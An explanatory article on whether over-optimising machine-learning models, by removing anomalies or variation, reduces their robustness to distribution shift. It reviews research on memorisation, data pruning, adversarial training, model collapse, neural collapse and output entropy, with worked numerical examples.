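# Robustness of over-optimised models to distribution shift

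## What the claim says: optimisation, anomalies, variance and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained to read X-rays at one hospital may do worse at another, where the machines, patients and staff practices are different. The less its performance falls, the more robust it is to the shift.

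According to one explanation, models perform worse under distribution shift because engineers tuned them too closely to their training data, training conditions or score, and in the process removed the anomalies and variation that would have prepared them for unfamiliar cases. The proposed remedy is a model that represents its own uncertainty, for instance by giving a range of answers with probabilities instead of one best answer. However, "optimisation", "anomaly" and "variance" each have several meanings here, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

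### Training as minimising an average

To train a model, engineers need a number to push down. For each training example a loss function measures how far the model's answer lies from the right one. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave the classic account of what happens next. Inputs x come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and each input has an answer y that follows from it with some fixed but unknown probability. The model is a function f(x, w) whose settings w training can adjust. Ideally training would minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over everything the distribution could produce:

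R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows P. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the ℓ examples to hand:

E(w) = (1/ℓ) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

This substitution is called empirical risk minimisation. Suppose a spam filter misfiles 30 of the 1,000 emails in its training set. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the filter's empirical risk is 0.03. Its risk, which may be higher, is the share it would misfile of all the email that could come from the same stream.

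Training error and later error can differ for two reasons. The first is too little data. Vapnik notes that when a flexible model is trained on few examples, even zero training errors do not guarantee a low error rate afterwards. More data from the same source closes that gap. The second is that the distribution may not stay fixed. If it changes, more data from the old distribution may not help at all. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) states that empirical risk minimisation offers no protection against such a mismatch.

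### Kinds of shift

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the relation between input and answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. For example, a disease may become more common but produce the same symptoms. In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word for the same drink depends on the region.

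The textbook illustrates covariate shift with a startup its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients but took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption while learning almost nothing about the disease.

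*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method can be robust to arbitrary concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. If every label flipped while the inputs stayed the same, so that all cats were now labelled "dogs", the inputs would contain no evidence of the change. Any claim of robustness therefore has to specify the shift.

Another type, sub-population shift, matters for the argument about anomalies. In this type, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists with the others, the data consist of several groups and only their proportions change.

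### A higher error rate from an unchanged model

Suppose a model reads road signs. It errs on 2% of common inputs, signs in clear weather, and on 40% of rare ones, signs under snow. If 5% of the signs it meets are snowy, its error rate is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039, or 3.9%.

In a region where 30% of signs are snowy, it is

0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.134, or 13.4%.

The error rate has more than tripled, although the model has not changed. The model was already weak on snowy signs, but the average error rate obscured this weakness. A rise in errors after a shift is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model was over-optimised.

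Optimisation involves choosing between models. Suppose a second model misclassifies 1% of clear signs and 50% of snowy ones. Its error rate on the original mix is 3.45%, compared with 3.9% for the first model, so empirical risk minimisation selects it. On the snowy mix, however, its error rate is 15.7%, compared with 13.4% for the first. The second model is the better choice only while fewer than one in eleven signs are snowy. Lower training loss leads to a worse result after the shift here because the second model is better on clear signs but worse on snowy ones. A third model that made fewer errors than the other two on both kinds of sign would have the lowest error rate under either mix, however hard its makers had optimised it.

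Engineers who know the new mix in advance can correct for it. They weight each snowy example by 6 (0.30 divided by 0.05) and each clear one by about 0.74, then minimise the weighted average loss. According to Dive into Deep Learning, this method requires that every input that appears in use had some chance of appearing in training. If someone had deleted the snowy signs as outliers, their weight would be infinite and there would be no examples to apply it to.

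### What counts as robust

In the example, the first model's error rate rises by 9.5 points and the second's by 12.25, so the first is more robust. It also has the lower error rate after the shift. In real comparisons, these two measures often disagree. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% with one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. It calls the first more robust, although the second is still slightly more accurate after the shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which sets out tests for trajectory prediction, warns that the size of the drop can also mislead, because a weak model may have little performance to lose.

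Taori and colleagues' answer was to compare each model with a trend. Among 78 standard image classifiers, accuracy on the usual test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected one almost perfectly. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies before and after the shift and β gives the accuracy that the trend predicts. A high ρ does not make a model useful. On a test that picks the worst of several neighbouring video frames, models hardened against tiny deliberate changes to pixels stood on average 6.7 points above the trend. The same hardening left ResNet-50 models, a common design, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than they were without it.

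The strength of the shift also affects accuracy. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained small networks on handwritten digits, either clean or with faint noise, and tested them on ten increasing levels of noise. The ordinarily trained networks that did best at level four averaged 77.8% accuracy at that level and 47.7% at level five.

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) builds these qualifications into its definition of robustness. It defines robustness as the relative stability of one thing (here, performance) under specified changes to another (here, the data), with limits on how far the data may change and how much performance may fall. A tool that supports clinical decisions should be allowed a smaller fall than a filter for fraudulent academic publishers.

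Someone still has to judge where to set the limit. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give the example of a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. The order itself is informative, since doctors tend to test people who seem ill. If the hospital changes its testing policy, the relationship between test orders and disease changes, which is a concept shift even though the disease is the same. With no limit on the change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is absurd. A model that ignored both the order and the result would be safe even there, but it would discard useful information in every ordinary hospital. Thams and colleagues instead measure the worst expected loss over a bounded set of plausible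 policies.

### What a model can be over-optimised for

A model is over-optimised when training or selection has continued past the point where improving the measured objective also improves the intended one. The two objectives can diverge in several places.

| Optimised too far for | What goes wrong | Where the damage appears |
|---|---|---|
| The training sample | The model fits peculiarities of those particular examples (overfitting) | On new data from the same distribution |
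| The training distribution | The model relies on patterns that hold only under the training conditions (spurious features) | After a shift, while ordinary test scores stay high |
| A benchmark or other proxy | The score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls | When someone measures that quality directly |
| The first stage of training, through sheer length | The model adapts badly to later training | After fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular task |

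Overfitting causes errors even without distribution shift, and a fresh sample from the same source will expose it. Over-optimisation for the training distribution is harder to detect. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. Testing on more rendered images would not have revealed the fault.

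The standard reference on proxies is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, two of which require only selection for a high score. In the simpler one, the score equals true quality plus random noise. Picking the top scorer partly selects for luck, so its quality will tend to fall short of its score, though it should still be better than average. In the other, which is more serious, the optimisation itself produces the distribution shift, because selection pushes towards extreme cases where nobody has checked that score and quality go together.

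"Past the point" can mean that further optimisation is useless or that it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between score and goal is very large, and that harm is more likely when the gap has a long-tailed distribution.

### Two kinds of anomaly, four kinds of variance

An anomaly is a data point unlike most others. Some are errors, and others are correct records of rare cases. If a weather station logs 55°C because its sensor failed and 41°C because the day was that hot, a filter that deletes unusual values may delete both. Knowing how the data arose can sometimes help separate the two kinds, but not always cleanly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so a reading from such a storm records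 a rare, real event but gets the wind speed wrong.

"Removing variance" is vaguer still, because the word can refer to the spread of four different things:

- Estimates across training samples. Engineers train the same kind of model on several samples and get somewhat different models. Less of this spread means less dependence on the luck of the draw.
- Internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its inputs. If two kinds of input end up with nearly the same numbers, later stages of the model can hardly tell them apart.
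- Outputs. A language model may give many different answers to one request, or almost the same answer every time.
- Predicted values. A forecaster who always stays near the seasonal average may predict temperatures between 18°C and 24°C in a month that runs from 10°C to 33°C.

Only some of this spread carries information about unusual conditions. Averaging several models reduces the dependence on a particular sample without removing rare examples from the data. But if a model merges its representations of snowy signs and blank walls, it loses a distinction it may need.

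### The argument in five steps

Once its terms are distinguished, the claim can be stated as an argument. The fourth step is meant to follow from the first three. The fifth is independent, because someone could accept that cleaning data reduces robustness and still doubt that modelling uncertainty restores any of it.

1. Optimisation exploits whatever raises the measured objective, including patterns that will not last. This does no harm, however, as long as the objective and the goal still move together.
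2. Anomalies and variation carry information about rare conditions. Yet a wrong label carries misinformation, and random noise carries nothing worth learning.
3. Unexpected inputs resemble those rare conditions. The next surprise may just as well resemble nothing in the training data, however carefully engineers preserved its oddities.
4. Removing anomalies and variation therefore costs robustness. It costs little if the model was never going to learn from a handful of rare examples, and the removal of errors in the same sweep may more than pay for it.
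5. A model that represents its uncertainty, both the part that more data could remove (epistemic) and the part that it could not (aleatoric), loses less under a shift. But its estimates of uncertainty come from the same training data as its answers, so the same shift can make both wrong.

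## Removing anomalies from the training data

Statisticians often have good reason to discard an anomaly. Suppose five thermometers in one room read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22°C. The mean and the median are both 20. If someone then mistypes the 18 as 180, the mean rises to 52.4, but the median rises only to 21.

Peter Huber gave this problem its standard form in 1964. In his contamination model the data come from

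P = (1 − ε)F + εG

where F is the distribution that the statistician wants to learn about, G is an arbitrary distribution of errors, and ε is the share of errors. The aim is an estimate that stays close to the truth about F whatever G looks like. The mean fails for any ε above zero, because a single value can drag it any distance. The median holds as long as errors make up less than half of the data. A trimmed mean is a compromise: the statistician sorts the values, cuts a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. Cutting one value from each end of the mistyped list leaves 20, 21 and 22, with a mean of 21. "Robust" in this literature means resistant to errors in the data, which is not the same as keeping up performance under a distribution shift.

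Loss functions differ in how sensitive they are to outliers. If a model must give one answer for a set of examples, minimising squared loss yields their mean and minimising absolute loss yields their median. The Huber loss is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, so an outlier's influence stops growing once its error is large. Engineers can also trim the data directly by computing each example's loss partway through training and deleting the examples with the highest losses. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this on the third pass through the data in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*. They reasoned that high-loss examples are outliers and are likely to include mislabelled examples.

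But correct pictures of rare things also tend to have a high loss. Huber's statistician can lose a few correct readings without much harm, because all the readings measure the same number and the rest are enough to estimate it. A bird classifier has to learn to recognise each species, and it may have only two or three odd-looking pictures of one of them.

### Examples that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved a formal version of this objection. He treats each class as a mixture of groups. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A learning algorithm may do badly on a group until it has seen at least one member. In a sample of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. Learning the label of such a lone example improves accuracy on about one future case in n if its group has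 a frequency of about 1/n, but gains practically nothing if the group is far rarer. Nobody can tell from the sample which kind of group a lone example came from, so an algorithm that skips the labels with no practical value will also skip some useful labels.

In one of his examples, half the data comes from 500 groups that each make up a thousandth of it, and the other half from 500,000 groups that each make up a millionth. A sample of n = 1,000 will contain about 184 lone examples from the larger groups and about 500 from the tiny ones. Someone who knew the frequencies could ignore the 500 with almost no loss of accuracy, but someone who didn't would have to keep all 684 to be sure of keeping the 184.

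Feldman calls these lone examples singletons. For any learning algorithm A, he proves that

error(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that A does not fit]

where both errors are averages over the possible learning problems, opt is the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, and fitting an example means giving it the label it had in training. The price per singleton is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

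Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The chance that a group appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appeared once. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000. An algorithm that guessed between two labels on all 684 singletons would get half wrong and lose about 9 percentage points of accuracy.

Feldman's main numerical case is a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With N = 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples (8,500) are singletons. An algorithm that got all the singletons wrong would lose 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, which reduces the excess error to about 7 points, on top of the 15% error that even the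 best algorithm would have.

How much error ignoring singletons adds depends on how rare the groups in the tail are. Feldman also proves that if every group is either common or extremely rare, with no frequencies near 1/n, ignoring all the singletons adds almost no error, however many there are. When labels may be wrong, fitting a singleton is still the best policy as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label. The added error from not fitting it shrinks as the gap between the probabilities of the recorded label and the runner-up narrows. If these are 80% and 15%, the added error is 65% of what it would be with perfect labels. Fitting a mislabelled example in a well-populated group can do harm, because the other examples in the group already indicate the right label.

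This result concerns error on new data from the training distribution. It extends to distribution shift only if the groups that become common after the shift were present but rare in training, and their labels stay the same. If such a sub-population shift takes a group from one case in 50,000 to one in 500, failing to learn its single training example adds a hundred times as much error. If the shift brings in groups that never appeared in training, the theorem gives no reason to think that memorising other rare groups will help.

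### Tests of the argument

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, set out to check whether real networks gain from memorising odd examples. They measure how far a network memorises the label of example i as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i]

where "correct" means matching the recorded label. If 95% of networks trained with a blurry picture of a bobsled label it as recorded, and only 15% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.80. Computing this exactly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Each network saw a random 70% of the images, so for any image they could compare the networks that had seen it with those that had not.

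About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. As a group, the memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even with mislabelled images included, but the difference was less than a point.

In a second test, closer to the theory, Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on at least one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. When they retrained without the training images in those pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from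 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of that drop was to be expected, since they had picked those test images for their dependence on the deleted ones. The strongest pairs were also almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. These made up less than a fifth of the total, but images from a new source would not have such close matches in the training set, so this part of the benefit would probably disappear under a distribution shift.

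Differentially private training offers indirect evidence, because it formally limits how much a model can depend on any one example and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. However, it also adds noise during training, which may itself reduce accuracy.

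If rare examples are worth keeping, deleting typical ones should do the least harm. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted "forgetting events", in which a network misclassifies a training example it had previously classified correctly. Some examples were never forgotten. They used these counts to decide which examples to leave out, and matched the best accuracy of the time after omitting a significant fraction of the data. According to Feldman and Zhang, the examples that networks never forget contribute little.

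Average accuracy can hide what deletion does to particular classes. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several methods of data pruning, which means deleting part of a training set to save computation. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples on which a network's predictions fluctuate most during training. It arguably had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it removed entire classes when it cut the data to a tenth of its original size.

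Vysogorets and colleagues' own method gives each class a quota proportional to its error rate and deletes examples at random within the class. If two equally large classes have accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the engineer wants to keep half of the data, the method keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. When they halved CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Worst-class accuracy matters under label shift because overall accuracy can't then fall below it.

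The result is weaker evidence about anomalies than it may seem. Within each class, the method deletes rare images as readily as common ones, so the improvement came from the balance between classes. Three of the rival methods tested came closer to protecting anomalies, since they kept hard examples and deleted easy ones. They did worse on the worst class than random deletion with the new quotas, so keeping hard examples was evidently not enough.

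Compression removes parts of the model rather than the data, but it also affects unusual cases most. To make a network small enough for a phone, engineers can set most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of compression. Zeroing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Zeroing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.60%, and 637 classes changed significantly. Some classes gained, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

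Hooker and colleagues then picked out the images on which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed ones. They asked 85 people to inspect 1,230 images, half of them from this group. The participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, against 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, again against 9%. Compression had changed the networks' answers on both mislabelled images and legitimate hard cases, much as Feldman's theory would predict. Hooker and colleagues wonder whether better data cleaning would take fewer resources than the extra weights used to learn such images.

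They also tested the networks under distribution shift, using photographs with artificial corruptions. Networks with 90% of their weights set to zero were 40% less accurate than the uncompressed networks under shot noise, a kind of speckle, and 8% less accurate under changes in brightness. The compressed networks were already 5% less accurate on clean images, so the brightness result is little evidence of lost robustness, but the noise result shows a real loss. It is harder to say whether forgetting rare examples causes this loss, because zeroing weights changes the whole network.

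### Where dropping hard examples helps

The best evidence for removal comes from adversarial training, in which engineers slightly alter each training image in whatever way most increases the model's loss, then train on the altered version so that the model resists deliberate tampering with its inputs. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted the 10,000 images that models most often got wrong during training from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. This raised accuracy on attacked images but lowered it on ordinary ones. Deleting the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered accuracy on attacked images.

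In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) repeated the comparison with far more data. When they added a million images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set, deleting hard examples no longer helped.

| Study | Deleted from the training data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Nothing | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Lee and colleagues | Hardest 10,000 images | 84.70% | 53.36% |
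| Lee and colleagues | Easiest 10,000 images | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Maroto and Frossard | Nothing | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Maroto and Frossard | Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Maroto and Frossard | Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |

Lee and colleagues attribute their gain to how adversarially trained networks learn hard images. Networks trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while networks trained only on the rest classified none of them correctly. Since nothing learned from the other images carried over, the networks must have memorised the hard ones.

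The same images were useful in ordinary training. A network trained normally on just the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% accuracy, close to the 78.46% reached with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest gave 8.68% accuracy under attack, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Whether a hard example helps or harms therefore depends on what the model is being trained to do.

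Maroto and Frossard suggest that deleting images near the boundary between two classes can help because a small alteration can move such an image into the other class. The altered image keeps its old label, so the training procedure creates a labelling error. In their simulations with a simple linear model, examples near the boundary were also the most informative once data were plentiful, which would explain why deleting them helps on a small dataset but not on a large one. On CIFAR-10, deletion improved resistance to attack during roughly the first 100 to 150 passes of training but reduced it by the end.

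Kaufmann and colleagues similarly found that deleting high-loss images from CIFAR-10 mainly hurt accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy under attack was only slightly lower than after random deletion. Their headline result on MNIST is weaker. Deleting the 60% of images with the highest and lowest losses raised accuracy under attack by 0.06 points, but the standard deviation between runs was more than 7 points.

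Lee and colleagues report that deleting hard images after 100 passes through the data also improved ordinary training, though by less than it improved adversarial training. The network had already seen the deleted images many times by then.

These gains are also specific to resistance to tampering, which does not imply resistance to distribution shift in general. The hardened ResNet-50 models that Taori and colleagues tested did worse than ordinary ones on neighbouring video frames. In both studies in the table, deleting the hardest images also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, the quantity that Feldman's theorem is about.

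### Resisting noise and keeping diversity

A filter for unusual examples catches both errors and rare cases, so making it stricter removes more of both. If a fifth of the unusual images have bad labels, as in Hooker and colleagues' sample, deleting every unusual image removes four adequately labelled images for each badly labelled one.

Feldman's analysis suggests that comparing an example's label with those of similar examples is a better way to decide what to remove than judging how odd the example is. If the label contradicts those of many similar examples, it is probably an error, and the model can learn the right answer from the others. An example with no similar ones may be the only source of information about its group, so it is worth keeping even if its label is somewhat doubtful. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. A network may represent a rare dark-coloured seagull much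 like a crow, so that its correct label looks like an error.

The amount of data matters as well. With a hundred examples of every rare group, an engineer could remove the most extreme few from each and lose little. The dilemma is hardest when a group has only one or two examples, because trimming then removes the whole group.

Instead of deleting an example, engineers can keep it and make the model rely on it less. Label smoothing does this by lowering the model's target confidence in an image's recorded label from 100% to, say, 90%, and spreading the remainder over all the classes. When Lee and colleagues applied it to only the hardest images, accuracy under attack improved about as much as it did with deletion, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only marginally. They also proposed increasing the smoothing with the difficulty of the image, partly because the best cut-off for deletion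 is hard to find. In their experiments, deleting more than the hardest 20% of images brought no further improvement, and this threshold varied with the strength of the attack.

Maroto and Frossard kept the images near the boundary but altered them less during training, and deleted easy images instead. Accuracy rose from 87.87% to 91.37% on ordinary images and barely changed under attack (58.57% before, 58.53% after). To limit the harm from anomalous images, altering them less looks better than deleting them, at least on CIFAR-10, where both groups ran their tests.

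### Generated data and filtered text

Rare cases can also disappear without anyone deleting them. Suppose a model learns from n examples and generates n new ones, a second model learns from those, and so on. A group with a frequency of 1/n has a 37% chance of being absent from the first generated set, even if the model has learned every frequency perfectly. Once the group is gone, no later model can reproduce it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

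When models are trained on data generated by earlier models, they first lose the tails of the original distribution, and later their output narrows until it hardly resembles the original. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned successive versions of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before, and performance on real text got worse. The decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

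Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually keep their old data. They proved that in linear regression, test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generated dataset replaces the last. If the generated data accumulate alongside the real data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first model. However, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in another regression setting, even a small fixed share of generated data can eventually stop larger datasets from improving the model.

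Generated data can even help when the training set also includes real data. The million generated images that Maroto and Frossard used are part of a leading method for adversarial training, in which 30% of the images in each pass are real. Repeated copying destroys the tails of the distribution when no real data replenish them.

Developers of language models also remove anomalies deliberately when they filter web text for quality. They commonly train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good reference documents from ordinary web pages, then keep only the pages that score highest. In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2025) found that this improved results on benchmark tasks but did not necessarily make the model better at predicting the reference documents. They attribute this to the classifier, which in effect filters the reference set too by favouring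 some kinds of good document over others. The selected pages therefore contain less of the variety found in the reference documents.

Filtering can also remove material that a model needs in order to recognise what its developers want it to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained language models with a billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The models trained on more 4chan posts wrote more toxic text by default. However, they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so correcting their internal representations as they generated text could suppress it with less damage to their other abilities.

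## Reducing variation in representations and outputs

Training can also reduce variation in a model's internal representations and its outputs. The model may represent rare examples with nearly the same internal numbers as common ones, or give one answer where it used to give several.

### Neural collapse

An image classifier converts an image into a list of numbers, its last-layer features, and then picks a class with a linear rule. Engineers often keep training after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss is still above zero. For example, if the network gives a picture of a cat a 60% probability of being a cat, its answer is right, but raising that probability to 99.9% still lowers the loss.

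Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three types of network on seven image datasets. The features of the training images in each class converged towards a single point, the class mean. The class means moved until every pair was equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. By the end, the network was in effect assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from the model collapse that generated data can cause.

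To measure it, they compare two kinds of spread:

Σ_W = average over all training images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Here h is an image's features, μ_c is the mean of its class and μ_G is the mean of all the images. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how much images differ from others in their class, and the between-class covariance Σ_B describes how much the classes differ from each other. The measure of collapse is

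Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where C is the number of classes, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † is a generalised inverse, so the formula in effect divides the first spread by the second. Lower values mean more collapse.

With only one feature, the two matrices are ordinary variances. Suppose two cat pictures have the values 1 and 3, and two dog pictures have 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 9, so the measure is 1/9 divided by 2, or about 0.056. If further training moves the values to 1.9, 2.1, 7.9 and 8.1, the measure falls to about 0.0006.

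Papyan and colleagues considered collapse beneficial. From when training error nearly vanished to the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. However, two of the three ImageNet networks became less accurate, one by 2.7 points. Deliberate changes to an image also had to be larger to fool the networks. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these gains provide little evidence about distribution shift.

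### The cost for new classes

If new images collapsed in the same way, the network would lose information about them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give an example with ten equally common kinds of image, five animals and five objects. A network trained only to tell animals from objects ends up mapping every image to one of two points. A classifier that uses those features can assign only one kind to each point, so its accuracy on the ten kinds cannot exceed 20%.

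But Hui and colleagues trained networks on five datasets and found that the features of test images did not collapse to a negligible spread on any of them. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the features of test images became more compact, while those of training images became less so. In principle, a network's features can collapse perfectly on its training set while the network gives random answers on everything else. Collapse on the training images therefore doesn't show that a network has lost the distinctions it would need for new ones.

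Even so, more collapsed networks did worse on new tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a network to sort eight CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, saved copies at different stages of training, and fine-tuned each copy to tell all eight classes apart. The more collapsed a copy was on its original training images, the lower its final accuracy. A similar test with odd and even handwritten digits gave the same result. But copies saved later had also trained for longer, so the collapse itself may not have caused the lower accuracy.

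Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, manipulated collapse directly. They expected it to make new classes harder to learn, because learning them requires features that preserve differences between images. But they thought it may make unfamiliar images easier to detect, because tight clusters leave empty space between the classes where an unfamiliar image can stand out.

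They therefore built networks in two parts. The first part, the encoder, has an extra term in its loss to discourage collapse:

L = L_class − (α/N) Σ log dₙ

where L_class is the usual classification loss, N is the number of images that the network processes together, dₙ is the distance from image n's features to those of its nearest neighbour, and α is 0.05. The loss rises as images crowd together. The second part, the projector, has fixed weights that encourage collapse. They used the encoder's features to learn new classes, and the whole network to detect unfamiliar images.

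Harun and colleagues trained three types of network on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other image collections, including flowers, birds and aircraft. They measured transfer by training a small classifier on the encoder's features for each new collection. They measured detection by setting a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counting how many unfamiliar ones it accepted.

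| Network | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, controlled | Detection error, ordinary | Detection error, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.54% | 41.85% | 94.92% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18 | 49.42% | 47.72% | 97.40% | 69.70% |
| ViT-T | 52.68% | 52.63% | 90.17% | 83.16% |

Accuracy on the original 100 classes fell by less than one percentage point in each case. Accepting images at random would give a detection error of 95%, so the ordinary networks were almost useless as detectors, and the controlled ones still accepted most unfamiliar images.

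In the controlled VGG17, the projector's features were more collapsed than the encoder's, and this lower variation made the network better at rejecting unfamiliar images but worse at learning from them. Detection error was 65.10% with the projector's features and 87.62% with the encoder's. Transfer error was 66.36% with the projector's features and 41.85% with the encoder's.

But the results don't show that collapse alone causes poor transfer. In ViT-T, the controlled encoder's features were much more spread out than the ordinary network's, with a collapse measure of 5.77 compared with 2.47, yet transfer error barely changed. In VGG17, the improvement depended on a change in normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's outputs. Harun and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation, which uses statistics from all the images in a batch, with a method that treats each image separately. When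 they put batch normalisation back, transfer error was 51.96%, higher than in the ordinary network. Batch normalisation increased collapse, but it also ties the features to the statistics of the training images, which may not suit new ones.

These tests also let the engineer train a new classifier for each new collection, so they don't measure how well a fixed classifier keeps its accuracy when its inputs shift.

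### Entropy in language models

Language models can lose variation in their outputs. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability p. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17.

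In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers have the model attempt each problem several times. They check the answers automatically and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely. Suppose the model produces answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If A is right and training raises its share to 90%, entropy falls to 0.33. If B is right and training raises its share to 30%, entropy rises to 0.61, though it would fall again once B passed 50%.

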